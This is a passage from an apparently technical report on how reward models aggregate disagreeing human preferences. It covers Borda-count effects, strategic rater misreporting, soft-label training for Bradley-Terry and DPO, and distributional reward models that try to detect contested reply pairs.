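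A finer embedding can change which option ranks first as well as improve the fit. If the embedding can't distinguish B from C, the two share one reward. A beats both by 60 to 40, so the best fit puts A 0.41 above them, and A ranks first. If the embedding separates B from C, B ranks first, and the excess loss summed over the three pairs falls from 0.69, all of it embedding loss, to 0.33, all of it agreement cost.

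In experiments on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and preferences between chatbot replies, Dong and colleagues found that embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as embeddings got larger. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If a larger embedding only adds distinctions, the trade-off alone can't explain that minimum, because the reward model could still give the same rewards as before, so its best possible loss would not rise. The increase in the total at larger sizes probably reflects imperfect fitting, limits on the rewards, or embeddings that don't simply add distinctions.

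Sharing parameters across replies can override unanimous votes. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank two replies in the opposite order from every rater. The weights that best fit all the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order.

### When raters have a reason to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the A, B, C example, if 21 of the sixty raters who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, B's share against C falls from 100% to 79%. B's average then drops to 59.5%, just below A's 60%, so A ranks first. With majority labels, the forty who prefer B can't gain by misreporting, because they can't change the result of either of A's contests.

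*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under one method designed for raters with different preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But any method that never rewards dishonesty can also do badly. With k raters, it can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility.

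Better results are possible under extra assumptions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One method that then gives raters no reason to misreport their views is to hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face, so that a vote on one choice affects nothing else. Another such method is to follow a rater picked at random. In the example, picking a rater at random would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average score of 3.2.

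Strategic voting is probably a minor problem for plausibility, because paid raters who judge whether replies make sense usually have no stake in the outcome and can't see how others voted. The risk is greater when a company learns from its own users, or when a claim's plausibility is politically disputed. Developers who compete on public leaderboards have a clearer motive to manipulate the results. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines how they can improve a model's rank by choosing which other models to enter. It also tests a version of the Borda count that gives 1 point for a rater's first choice, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Under this version, A beats B by 73.3 to 70, and A still wins if C drops out.

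### Which rule suits plausibility?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count does not select the option that three out of five people rank first, and calls the result counterintuitive. When people are judging plausibility, whether this result is a fault depends on why the others disagree.

Suppose reply A contains a mistake that only some raters notice, such as the claim that Rosalie Gascoigne helped to inspire Miró. Raters who notice it give replies A, B and C scores of 1, 5 and 4, and the other raters give them 4, 3 and 2. B should rank first, but how many raters must notice the mistake before it does?

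| Rule | Share of raters needed to put B first |
|---|---|
| Mean score | More than 20% |
| Every vote, all three pairs equally common | More than 33% |
| Majority labels | More than 50% |

The mean does best here because it accounts for how much worse these raters find A. But the same ratings could arise if A used a good idiom that some raters don't know and therefore find senseless. The mean would then let a mistaken group of just over 20% push a sensible reply out of first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

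The ratings are identical in these two cases, so no rule that uses only the ratings can distinguish them. If raters disagree about a fact, it makes more sense to have someone check the fact than to take a vote, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

Sometimes both groups are right, because the reply makes sense to some readers and not to others. The mean then measures how much sense the reply makes to an average reader. B also seems the safer choice for a chatbot that doesn't know who is reading, since nobody gave it less than a 3. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable replies like B, and that critics think it rewards blandness. Blandness is a bigger drawback in a story than in an answer to a practical question.

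Developers who want to avoid replies that some readers find senseless may need a rule that penalizes uneven scores. One option is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Replies X and Y both have a mean of 3.4, but X's scores multiply to 200 and Y's to 432, so Y ranks first. The result depends on where the scale starts. If the lowest score were 0 instead of 1, a single rater could reduce a reply's product to zero.

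The choice of rule also depends on what developers have recorded. They can't calculate a mean or a product of scores from comparisons alone, and if they kept only majority labels, they can't calculate the Borda count either.

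## How does training on soft labels work?

Developers who kept the individual votes can train a reward model on the share of raters who preferred each reply. This takes only a small change to the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

### The loss and where it settles

Let m be the reward of reply A minus the reward of reply B, and let q be the share of raters who preferred A. The model predicts that a share σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(-m)) will prefer A. The soft-label loss is

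loss = -q log σ(m) - (1 - q) log(1 - σ(m))

The first term is the ordinary loss for a vote for A and the second is the loss for a vote for B, each weighted by its share of the votes. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 - σ(m)), so the first term contributes -q(1 - σ(m)) to the gradient and the second contributes (1 - q)σ(m). Their sum is

gradient = σ(m) - q

Training moves the gap m in the opposite direction to the gradient, so m grows when the predicted share is below the actual share and shrinks when it is above. It settles where the two shares are equal, at m = log(q/(1 - q)). For a 60-40 split, that is log 1.5, or about 0.405. A hard label sets q to 1, so the gradient is negative at every finite m and m keeps growing.

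| Reward gap | Predicted share for A | Gradient, soft label of 60% | Gradient, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | -0.10 | -0.50 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0 | -0.40 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.28 | -0.12 |

At first the hard label widens the gap five times as strongly. By a gap of 2, the two labels pull in opposite directions.

When raters disagree, the soft-label loss stays above zero even if the prediction is exactly right. Its minimum for a 60-40 split is 0.67, so a high loss on contested pairs doesn't necessarily mean that the model fits them badly. Subtracting the minimum leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far predicted shares are from actual ones. If 60% of raters call a reply sensible, the divergence is 0.005 for a prediction of 65% and 0.56 for a prediction of 95%.

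The same loss works for ratings from 1 to 5, with one term for each point on the scale, but it doesn't depend on the order of the ratings. If nobody gave a reply a 1 or a 2, moving predicted probability from 1 to 2 leaves the loss unchanged.

### Keeping every vote leads to the same target

Suppose three raters prefer A, two prefer B, and developers enter the votes as five separate records. Each vote for A has a gradient of σ(m) - 1 and each vote for B has a gradient of σ(m). The average is

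(3(σ(m) - 1) + 2σ(m))/5 = σ(m) - 0.6

This is the soft-label gradient, so keeping every vote and training on soft labels lead to the same target. The Borda count theorem for pooled votes therefore applies to soft labels, which would still rank B first in the earlier example with replies A, B and C. The methods differ only when some pairs have more votes than others. If each vote is a separate record, a pair with ten votes counts twice as much as a pair with five, but soft labels give both pairs equal weight unless developers adjust for this.

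Training on one randomly drawn vote at a time also gives the same average gradient as training on the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this for any number of answer options in *Same Target, Different Basins*. The random draws add only noise. For a choice between two replies, the variance of this noise is q(1 - q), where q is the share of votes for one reply, so it is 0.24 for a 60-40 split and zero for a unanimous vote.

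They tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, with about 50 labels per photograph. Image classifiers trained on soft labels had an average loss of 0.510 against the human labels. Classifiers trained on one vote per image, redrawn on every pass through the data, had a loss of 0.505, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Classifiers trained on majority labels had a loss of 0.728. When the researchers shuffled the label shares among the images, accuracy fell to 12%, so soft labels work only if each item keeps its own.

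The votes also had to be redrawn often. When the classifier saw the same drawn vote for 50 passes before a new one, the loss rose to 0.669. Preference datasets with one rater per pair have no second vote to draw, although a model trained for a single pass over the data has less opportunity to memorize the first.

### What a 60% share can mean

The gradient depends on the votes only through q, so populations that differ in important ways can produce the same reward gap. All four populations in this table give A 60% of the vote:

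| Population | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who would choose "no preference" if they could |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference and pick at random | 40% | 80% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 40% of the time | 40% | 0% |

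A reward model trained on any of them settles at a reward gap of 0.405, so the gap is the same whether everyone shares a weak preference or two groups are firmly split.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can tell such populations apart from anonymous votes if raters must choose one of the replies. As with ratings, asking the same raters again shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. If two different raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, the excess comes from stable differences between people. In the table, two different raters disagree 48% of the time in every population. Raters disagree with their own earlier answers 48% of the time in the first population and never in the second, so the excess is zero in the first and 48 points in the second.

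A "no preference" option separates the last two populations, which repeated questions can't do. Developers still need repeated questions to separate the first population from the second. The proof assumes that people without a preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin. If they tend to pick the reply they see first, developers can learn even less from the votes. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 votes for each comparison in their simulations, far more than preference datasets have. Developers would therefore have to pool similar pairs to make such estimates.

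*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes asking raters for probabilities as a second way to obtain soft labels, besides pooling votes. If developers keep only the average, they still can't tell whether raters were unsure or disagreed with each other. Five raters who each say there is a 60% chance that A is better produce the same label as a three-to-two vote for A.

A vote share can also hide a strong objection. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), everyone values the first of two replies at 0.5. 90% of people value the second at 1, but the remaining 10% find it offensive and value it at -10. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the second reply gets 56% of the votes. Soft-label training would then give the second reply a reward 0.24 higher than the first, although its average value is -0.1, compared with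 0.5 for the first.

### Soft labels from three or five raters

A soft label is an estimate, and with few raters it is a rough one. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would prefer A:

| | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the share for A | 28 points | 22 points | 10 points |
| Chance that most of the panel prefers B | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| Chance that the panel is unanimous | 28% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

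Three raters can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so they can't produce a share of 60%. When all three agree, the soft label is the same as a hard label, and the reward gap again has no finite optimum. With five raters, a three-to-two vote is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

These errors average out if a reward model learns from many similar pairs, because soft labels are right on average. The errors do more harm when a model fits each pair closely. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated small panels by drawing between 5 and 50 labels per image from the full set. Showing the model one vote at a time gave a lower loss than soft labels in all 12 comparisons, for example 0.565 compared with 0.586 with five labels. But none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the soft-label models did worse with 50 labels than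 with 25, so chance clearly affected the results.

Another remedy is to pull small samples towards an even split. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the raw share with

(votes for A + c)/(all votes + 2c)

With c = 1, a vote of three to two becomes 57% instead of 60%, and a unanimous vote of five becomes 86% instead of 100%. The gap for the unanimous pair now settles at 1.79. A single vote becomes 67%, so training no longer widens the gap without limit, even when each pair has only one label.

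The correction works best when opinion is divided. For a true share of 60%, it reduces the typical error of a five-rater label from 22 points to 16. For a true share of 95%, it increases the error from 10 points to 15, because it makes near-unanimous pairs look more contested than they are. Developers could choose c to match how often their raters agree.

### Soft-label versions of DPO

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward gap is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B from the frozen original model. At β = 0.1, which Cho and colleagues used, a gap of 0.405 means that the odds of A over B are multiplied by 1.5^10, or about 58. Unlike ordinary DPO, the soft-label loss limits this gap.

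An early soft-label version, conservative DPO, gives every pair the same target, such as 70% for the winner. Cho and colleagues instead calculate a target for each pair from its votes. They trained two language models on comments from Reddit and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with the models' replies before preference training. These are the win rates for the larger model, LLaMA 7B:

| Training method | Reddit prompts | Other prompts |
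|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, 70% for every winner | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Soft labels from vote counts | 51.8% | 55.4% |

DPO made this model worse. Much of the improvement came from setting any limit at all, since the constant target recovered most of the loss. Using the vote counts added about three more points, with a standard error of about two points for each win rate. DPO did not make the smaller model worse, and vote counts raised its win rates by about one point or less.

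The Reddit votes are also an imperfect substitute for a panel's judgments. Readers vote on comments one at a time, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Scores of 15 and 14 therefore don't mean that 29 people compared the two comments.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that training a language model to match the share of raters who prefer each reply can make it write worse replies. Suppose the original model considers reply B 1,000 times as probable as reply A, but 60% of raters prefer A. At β = 0.1, training to the 60% target leaves B about 17 times as probable as A, so the model will still nearly always write the less popular reply.

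The paper's alternative, geometric DPO, multiplies the reward gap by 2q - 1 before applying the usual DPO loss:

loss = -log σ((2q - 1)m)

In geometric DPO, an even split makes the multiplier zero, so the pair has no effect. A 60% share gives a multiplier of 0.2, and the loss still widens the gap without limit, but more slowly. At a gap of 2, a 60% label widens the gap with a strength of 0.08 under geometric DPO and 0.12 under ordinary DPO, while conservative DPO narrows it with a strength of 0.28. Geometric DPO treats the share as a weight for the pair, and the resulting gap does not estimate how many people prefer A.

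In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to write plans for everyday activities, such as seeing a movie. Judging whether the steps of a plan make sense is fairly close to judging plausibility. Geometric DPO won 72% of comparisons against plans by GPT-4, and ordinary DPO won 66%. Conservative DPO, this time with a separate soft label for each pair, won 36%. But it was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. Whether to match the vote share may therefore depend on whether developers want a model to predict judgments or write replies.

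The soft labels in that experiment came from the language model PaLM 2-L, not from human votes. They were based on the probabilities it gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)", and the same model also judged the results. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two other ways to get soft labels from a language model: asking it repeatedly and averaging its choices, or asking for a numerical score. All three methods measure one model's uncertainty, which is a poor guide to human disagreement about plausibility, since the models that rated ProbCOPA's everyday inferences varied much less than people did.

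More recent work records the strength of a preference separately. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that votes determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise in people's choices. A gap of 0.405 with ordinary noise and a gap of 4.05 with ten times as much noise both lead to a 60% share of the votes. Their method uses strength ratings from 1 to 3 and favours larger gaps where the rating is higher. It also estimates the noise in judgments for each prompt. Nearly all prompts in their data had only one pair of replies, which isn't enough to determine the noise, so the estimate comes from patterns across prompts.

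To test whether the strength of a preference predicts agreement between raters, they used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people rate each pair of replies. They held out one rater's judgment at a time and looked only at pairs where all the other raters preferred the same reply. When the others' preference was weak, the held-out rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was moderate or strong, the held-out rater agreed in all 3,929 judgments. This surprising result could arise if the dataset leaves out pairs whose raters differed widely, because a strong preference would then never appear alongside an opposite one.

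### Soft and hard labels on the same data

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets: the 3,113 inference items from ChaosNLI, 3,700 texts from POPQUORN that people had rated for politeness, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover different levels of disagreement. The researchers used existing models to turn each text or image into numbers, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. They searched for the best settings for each type of label, then repeated the training ten times.

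Accuracy in the table is agreement with the majority label. Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread over the options and is zero when everyone agrees. The last row shows how closely the entropy of the model's predictions followed the entropy of the human labels.

| | ChaosNLI | POPQUORN | CIFAR-10H selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per item | 100 | 6.7 | 50 |
| Accuracy, hard labels | 51.8% | 52.0% | 78.5% |
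| Accuracy, soft labels | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| KL divergence, hard labels | 0.367 | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| KL divergence, soft labels | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.406 |
| Correlation of entropies, hard to soft | 0.13 to 0.28 | 24% higher | 0.35 to 0.49 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human shares on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their detailed results show reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. The reduction is unsurprising because soft-label training directly minimizes this divergence and hard-label training does not. Making the hard-label model's predictions less confident by a constant amount might close part of the gap.

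The correlations are more informative, since a constant adjustment wouldn't by itself show which items divide people. On ChaosNLI, soft labels more than doubled the correlation to 0.28, which is still weak. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found something similar for Arabic comments that people had labelled as sexist or not. Models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones. They beat a simple word-frequency baseline by just 0.01 to 0.08 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

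Neither study tested plausibility. Singh and colleagues left out ChaosNLI's story items, which come closest to it.

### Better majorities or the spread itself?

Collecting more labels can reveal disagreement, but it can also change the majority label. If the original label was a mistake, a model trained on soft labels may improve only because the most common answer is now right. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*.

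In one study, 480 people labeled handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and ambiguous digits that a program made by blending two numerals. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Each image had about six raters, and an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes" in the main soft labels. The new raters' majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones.

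The researchers then trained each of three small neural networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, measured against the new majority labels, as a range over the three networks.

| Test images | From original to new majority labels | From new majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raters agreed | -0.9 to +0.6 points | +1.2 to +1.9 points |
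| MNIST, raters disagreed | -0.4 to +1.7 points | +0.9 to +4.9 points |
| Blended, raters agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 points | +4.0 to +7.1 points |
| Blended, raters disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 points | +4.4 to +6.3 points |

On blended digits that people found easy to read, most of the improvement came from corrected majority labels. On images that people disagreed about, the spread of labels usually contributed more. Soft labels also helped with unanimous images. The soft and majority labels for those images are identical, so the benefit must come from training on the images that people disagreed about.

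Training on soft labels had a larger effect on the predicted shares. For blended images that people disagreed about, the best of the three networks had a KL divergence of 0.91 after training on majority labels and 0.48 after training on soft labels. About six raters per image were enough for this improvement.

A program had already given the blended digits soft labels, which could be compared with the human ones. On images that people disagreed about, the best network trained on the program's labels matched the program's top choice 88% of the time but the human majority only 56%. Training on human soft labels raised agreement with the human majority to 65%. When networks were trained on the program's labels, their confidence also had little relation to how unsure people were. In one network, the correlation between confidence and the share of people who answered "unsure" was -0.10 with the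 program's labels and -0.72 with human soft labels.

These results concern small networks and one way of generating labels, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the findings carry over to language. Disagreement about a blurred digit is also simpler than disagreement about a reply. People who misread a digit are usually trying to identify the same shape, while readers of a reply may disagree about what would make it sensible.

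### Soft labels in reward models

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on preference data in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either vote shares or majority labels, then checked how well the models predicted preferences in two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

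| Training data and benchmark | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Brier score, soft | Brier score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons, but majority labels had a clear advantage in the fourth. On PPE, both majority-label models and one of the soft-label models gave less accurate probabilities than a constant prediction of 50%. The models were trained on ratings of general quality, so these results don't show how soft labels would work for plausibility alone.

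Fang and colleagues confirmed that soft labels produced smaller reward gaps. A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only through smaller gaps, so they and some other researchers train reward models to predict a separate variance for each reply.

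## Can a reward model represent disagreement?

Training on soft labels should make a Bradley-Terry reward model give two replies closer scores when raters disagree about them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models trained on real votes don't do this.

### Contested pairs in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of two preference datasets to release the raters' individual judgments. Before that, public preference datasets had included either one rater's judgment per pair or a single label combining several raters' judgments.

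MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, with four raters per pair. Each rater chose a reply or called a tie, and said whether the chosen reply was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of one point between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

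They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different replies and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are contested. The definition is broad, since it includes pairs where three raters strongly prefer one reply and the fourth slightly prefers the other. Significant preferences in both directions are rarer, occurring in 74 of the 500 test pairs from MultiPref and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2.

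### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

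| Cause | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a risk justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
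| Capabilities | Whether to say the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Answer against refusal | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some raters miss or think minor | 14% | 24% |

Underspecified prompts and errors are the most relevant to plausibility. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One reply described itself as a server, and the other printed a server's command prompt. Each makes sense on one reading of the request. In another pair, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One reply named a method for factoring numbers, and the other named a method for listing primes. Neither method finds a generator by itself, but both sound plausible to someone who doesn't know that.

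These two causes together affect at most 34% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 46% of those in HelpSteer2. Most of the other causes concern style or refusals, so the datasets provide little evidence of how often people disagree over whether a reply makes sense.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text, and didn't ask the raters for reasons or have them judge the pairs again. When two replies differ in length, the text alone can't show whether raters disagreed because of length, for some other reason, or because a careless rater chose at random.

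### Ordinary reward models miss the split

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, once on majority labels and once on every vote. The table shows the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model gave to the reply it preferred.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
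| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, strong preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence about as much on pairs where raters agreed as on pairs where they disagreed. On MultiPref, the model trained this way was slightly more confident about pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions than about pairs where they agreed.

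The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap indicates a contested pair. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every vote did not help.

### Why smaller gaps don't reveal a split

The soft-label gradient pulls each pair's gap towards the value that matches its vote share, but a reward model can predict that value for new pairs only if it can tell from the text which ones will divide people. Suppose half of the pairs that look alike to the model are unanimous and the other half split 60 to 40. The loss is then smallest when the model predicts 80% for all of them, which is a gap of 1.39, although the split pairs should have a gap of 0.41. Keeping every vote therefore makes the gaps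 smaller on average, but not specifically for the pairs that divide people. Soft-label classifiers had similar trouble with ChaosNLI, even with 100 labels per item.

The model's learned style preferences could make this worse. If most raters prefer longer replies, the model will reward length, and two replies of very different lengths will get a large gap in reward. But length was also the most common source of disagreement, so large gaps may come from the same differences that raters disagree about.

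Even a model that predicted every vote share correctly couldn't distinguish a tie from an even split, because the correct gap is zero for both. The trained models gave their smallest gaps to ties, so searching for small gaps will turn up ties before disagreements. If the agreed pairs in the detection test included ties, this could explain why some scores fell below chance.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

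A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of one score. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the reward for a reply follows a normal curve with those values. A rater's preference depends on the difference between the two rewards, which also follows a normal curve:

mean of the difference = μA - μB

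standard deviation of the difference = √(σA² + σB² - 2ρσAσB)

The model includes the correlation ρ because someone who likes one of two similar replies will probably like the other. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. For example, if both replies' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of their difference is 2.83 when ρ is zero. If three of four raters call a tie and the constant is 1, ρ is 0.75 and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.41.

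Fixed boundaries then turn the difference into labels. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same boundaries with a minus sign apply to B. The predicted probability of each label is the area under the curve between its boundaries:

| Mean and standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
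|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 0 and 3 | 30.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 2 and 1 | 69.1% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The first two rows have the same mean, and a Bradley-Terry model would predict 50% for both. The normal curves distinguish the pair that most people find equal from the pair that splits people into two strongly opposed groups. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the areas under the curves and the shares of raters who gave each label.

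The researchers choose between replies by comparing the means. To find contested pairs, they subtract a multiple of σA + σB from the distance between the means. A low result suggests that the pair is contested.

### Predicting the share of each score

HelpSteer2 has separate scores for each reply, so Zhang and colleagues could also train a classifier to predict what share of raters would give a reply each score from 1 to 5. The classifier ranks replies by their expected score and flags a reply as contested when the joint probability of a 1 and a 5 is high. If the joint probability is the product of the two shares, Reply X, with scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, would get 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and Reply Y would get zero. This measure misses milder splits, since a reply that half the raters score 4 and half score 2 would also get zero.

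The classifier suits graded plausibility judgments better than a normal curve because it can put half its probability at each end of the scale when readers are split.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
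| Mean and spread, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over five scores | no data | no data | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here means agreement with individual raters, so no model could reach 100%. The new methods detect contested pairs better than chance, but not well, with little or no loss of accuracy. The classifier, with an AUROC of 0.648, ranks an agreed pair above a contested one about a third of the time. With test sets of this size, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

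Later work suggests that strong splits are the hardest to predict. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* reports a moderate correlation between actual variance and the variance models predicted from the item alone, but the models often underestimated how far raters split into opposing camps. Some models were trained using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far predicted probability must move along the scale to match the human ratings. Unlike KL divergence, it takes the order of the scores into account.

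*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares the predictions of another kind of distributional model with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. The predictions had several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. That is encouraging, but each reply has only three to five ratings, which is too few to show whether its readers form separate groups.

### Learning a spread from votes alone

The 2023 method in the table is distributional preference learning, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also proved the Borda count theorem. They designed it to show how much scores vary with hidden context, such as who the rater is. Unlike uncertainty from having little data, this variation would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

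One version predicts the mean and variance of a reply's score. The other assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. This second version calculates the chance that reply A beats reply B as the probability that A scores higher, plus half the probability that they score the same. Both versions learn only from which reply won. Zhang and colleagues added information about ties and strength of preference, which may account for much of their improvement.

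Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half valued it at twice its number and half at zero. The models correctly predicted a wide spread of values for options above 0.8.

They then used Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply and others the less harmful one. The models' input did not include the instruction each rater had followed. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they calculated r², the variance of the predicted means divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. A lower r² means that hidden context matters more.

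| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions showed the conflict when the data were mixed. But r² is 0.53 for mixed data in one column and for harmlessness data alone in the other, so it is useful only for comparing models of the same type.

A developer can use the predicted spread to be cautious, ranking replies by a low quantile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the value that a reply's score falls below only 1% of the time. They tested it on pairs of a safe and a harmful reply to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. The version with a set of scores did so in 32% of cases when it used means but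 only 13% when it used the low quantile, and it judged helpfulness on other prompts equally well. The mean-and-variance version improved less, from 31% to 20%, and lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The benefit came from using the low quantile, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they used means. The researchers ranked existing replies and did not train a chatbot with the method.

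The same approach would favour Y over X in the five-rater example. Both have a mean score of 3.4, but the 10% quantile of a normal curve fitted to each one's scores is 1.3 for X and 2.8 for Y.

### Why comparisons can't fix the spread

If raters only choose a winner, and their rewards for the two replies are independent, the mean-and-variance model gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μA - μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

Fang and colleagues point out that many different sets of means and standard deviations give the same probabilities. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the probabilities unchanged, as it does with Bradley-Terry rewards, and so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation.

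Raters compare replies to the same prompt, so their votes are also consistent with a different multiplier for each prompt. A larger predicted spread for one prompt therefore may not mean that people disagree more about it. A single vote share also isn't enough to identify which of the two replies is contested. An even split provides no information about spread, because two equal means give 50% whatever the standard deviations are. In the artificial test, each option could be compared with many others, but most preference datasets have only one or two pairs per prompt.

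Zhang and colleagues use fixed boundaries, which remove some of this freedom because a wider spread then predicts more frequent strong preferences. These boundaries still apply only to the difference between two replies.

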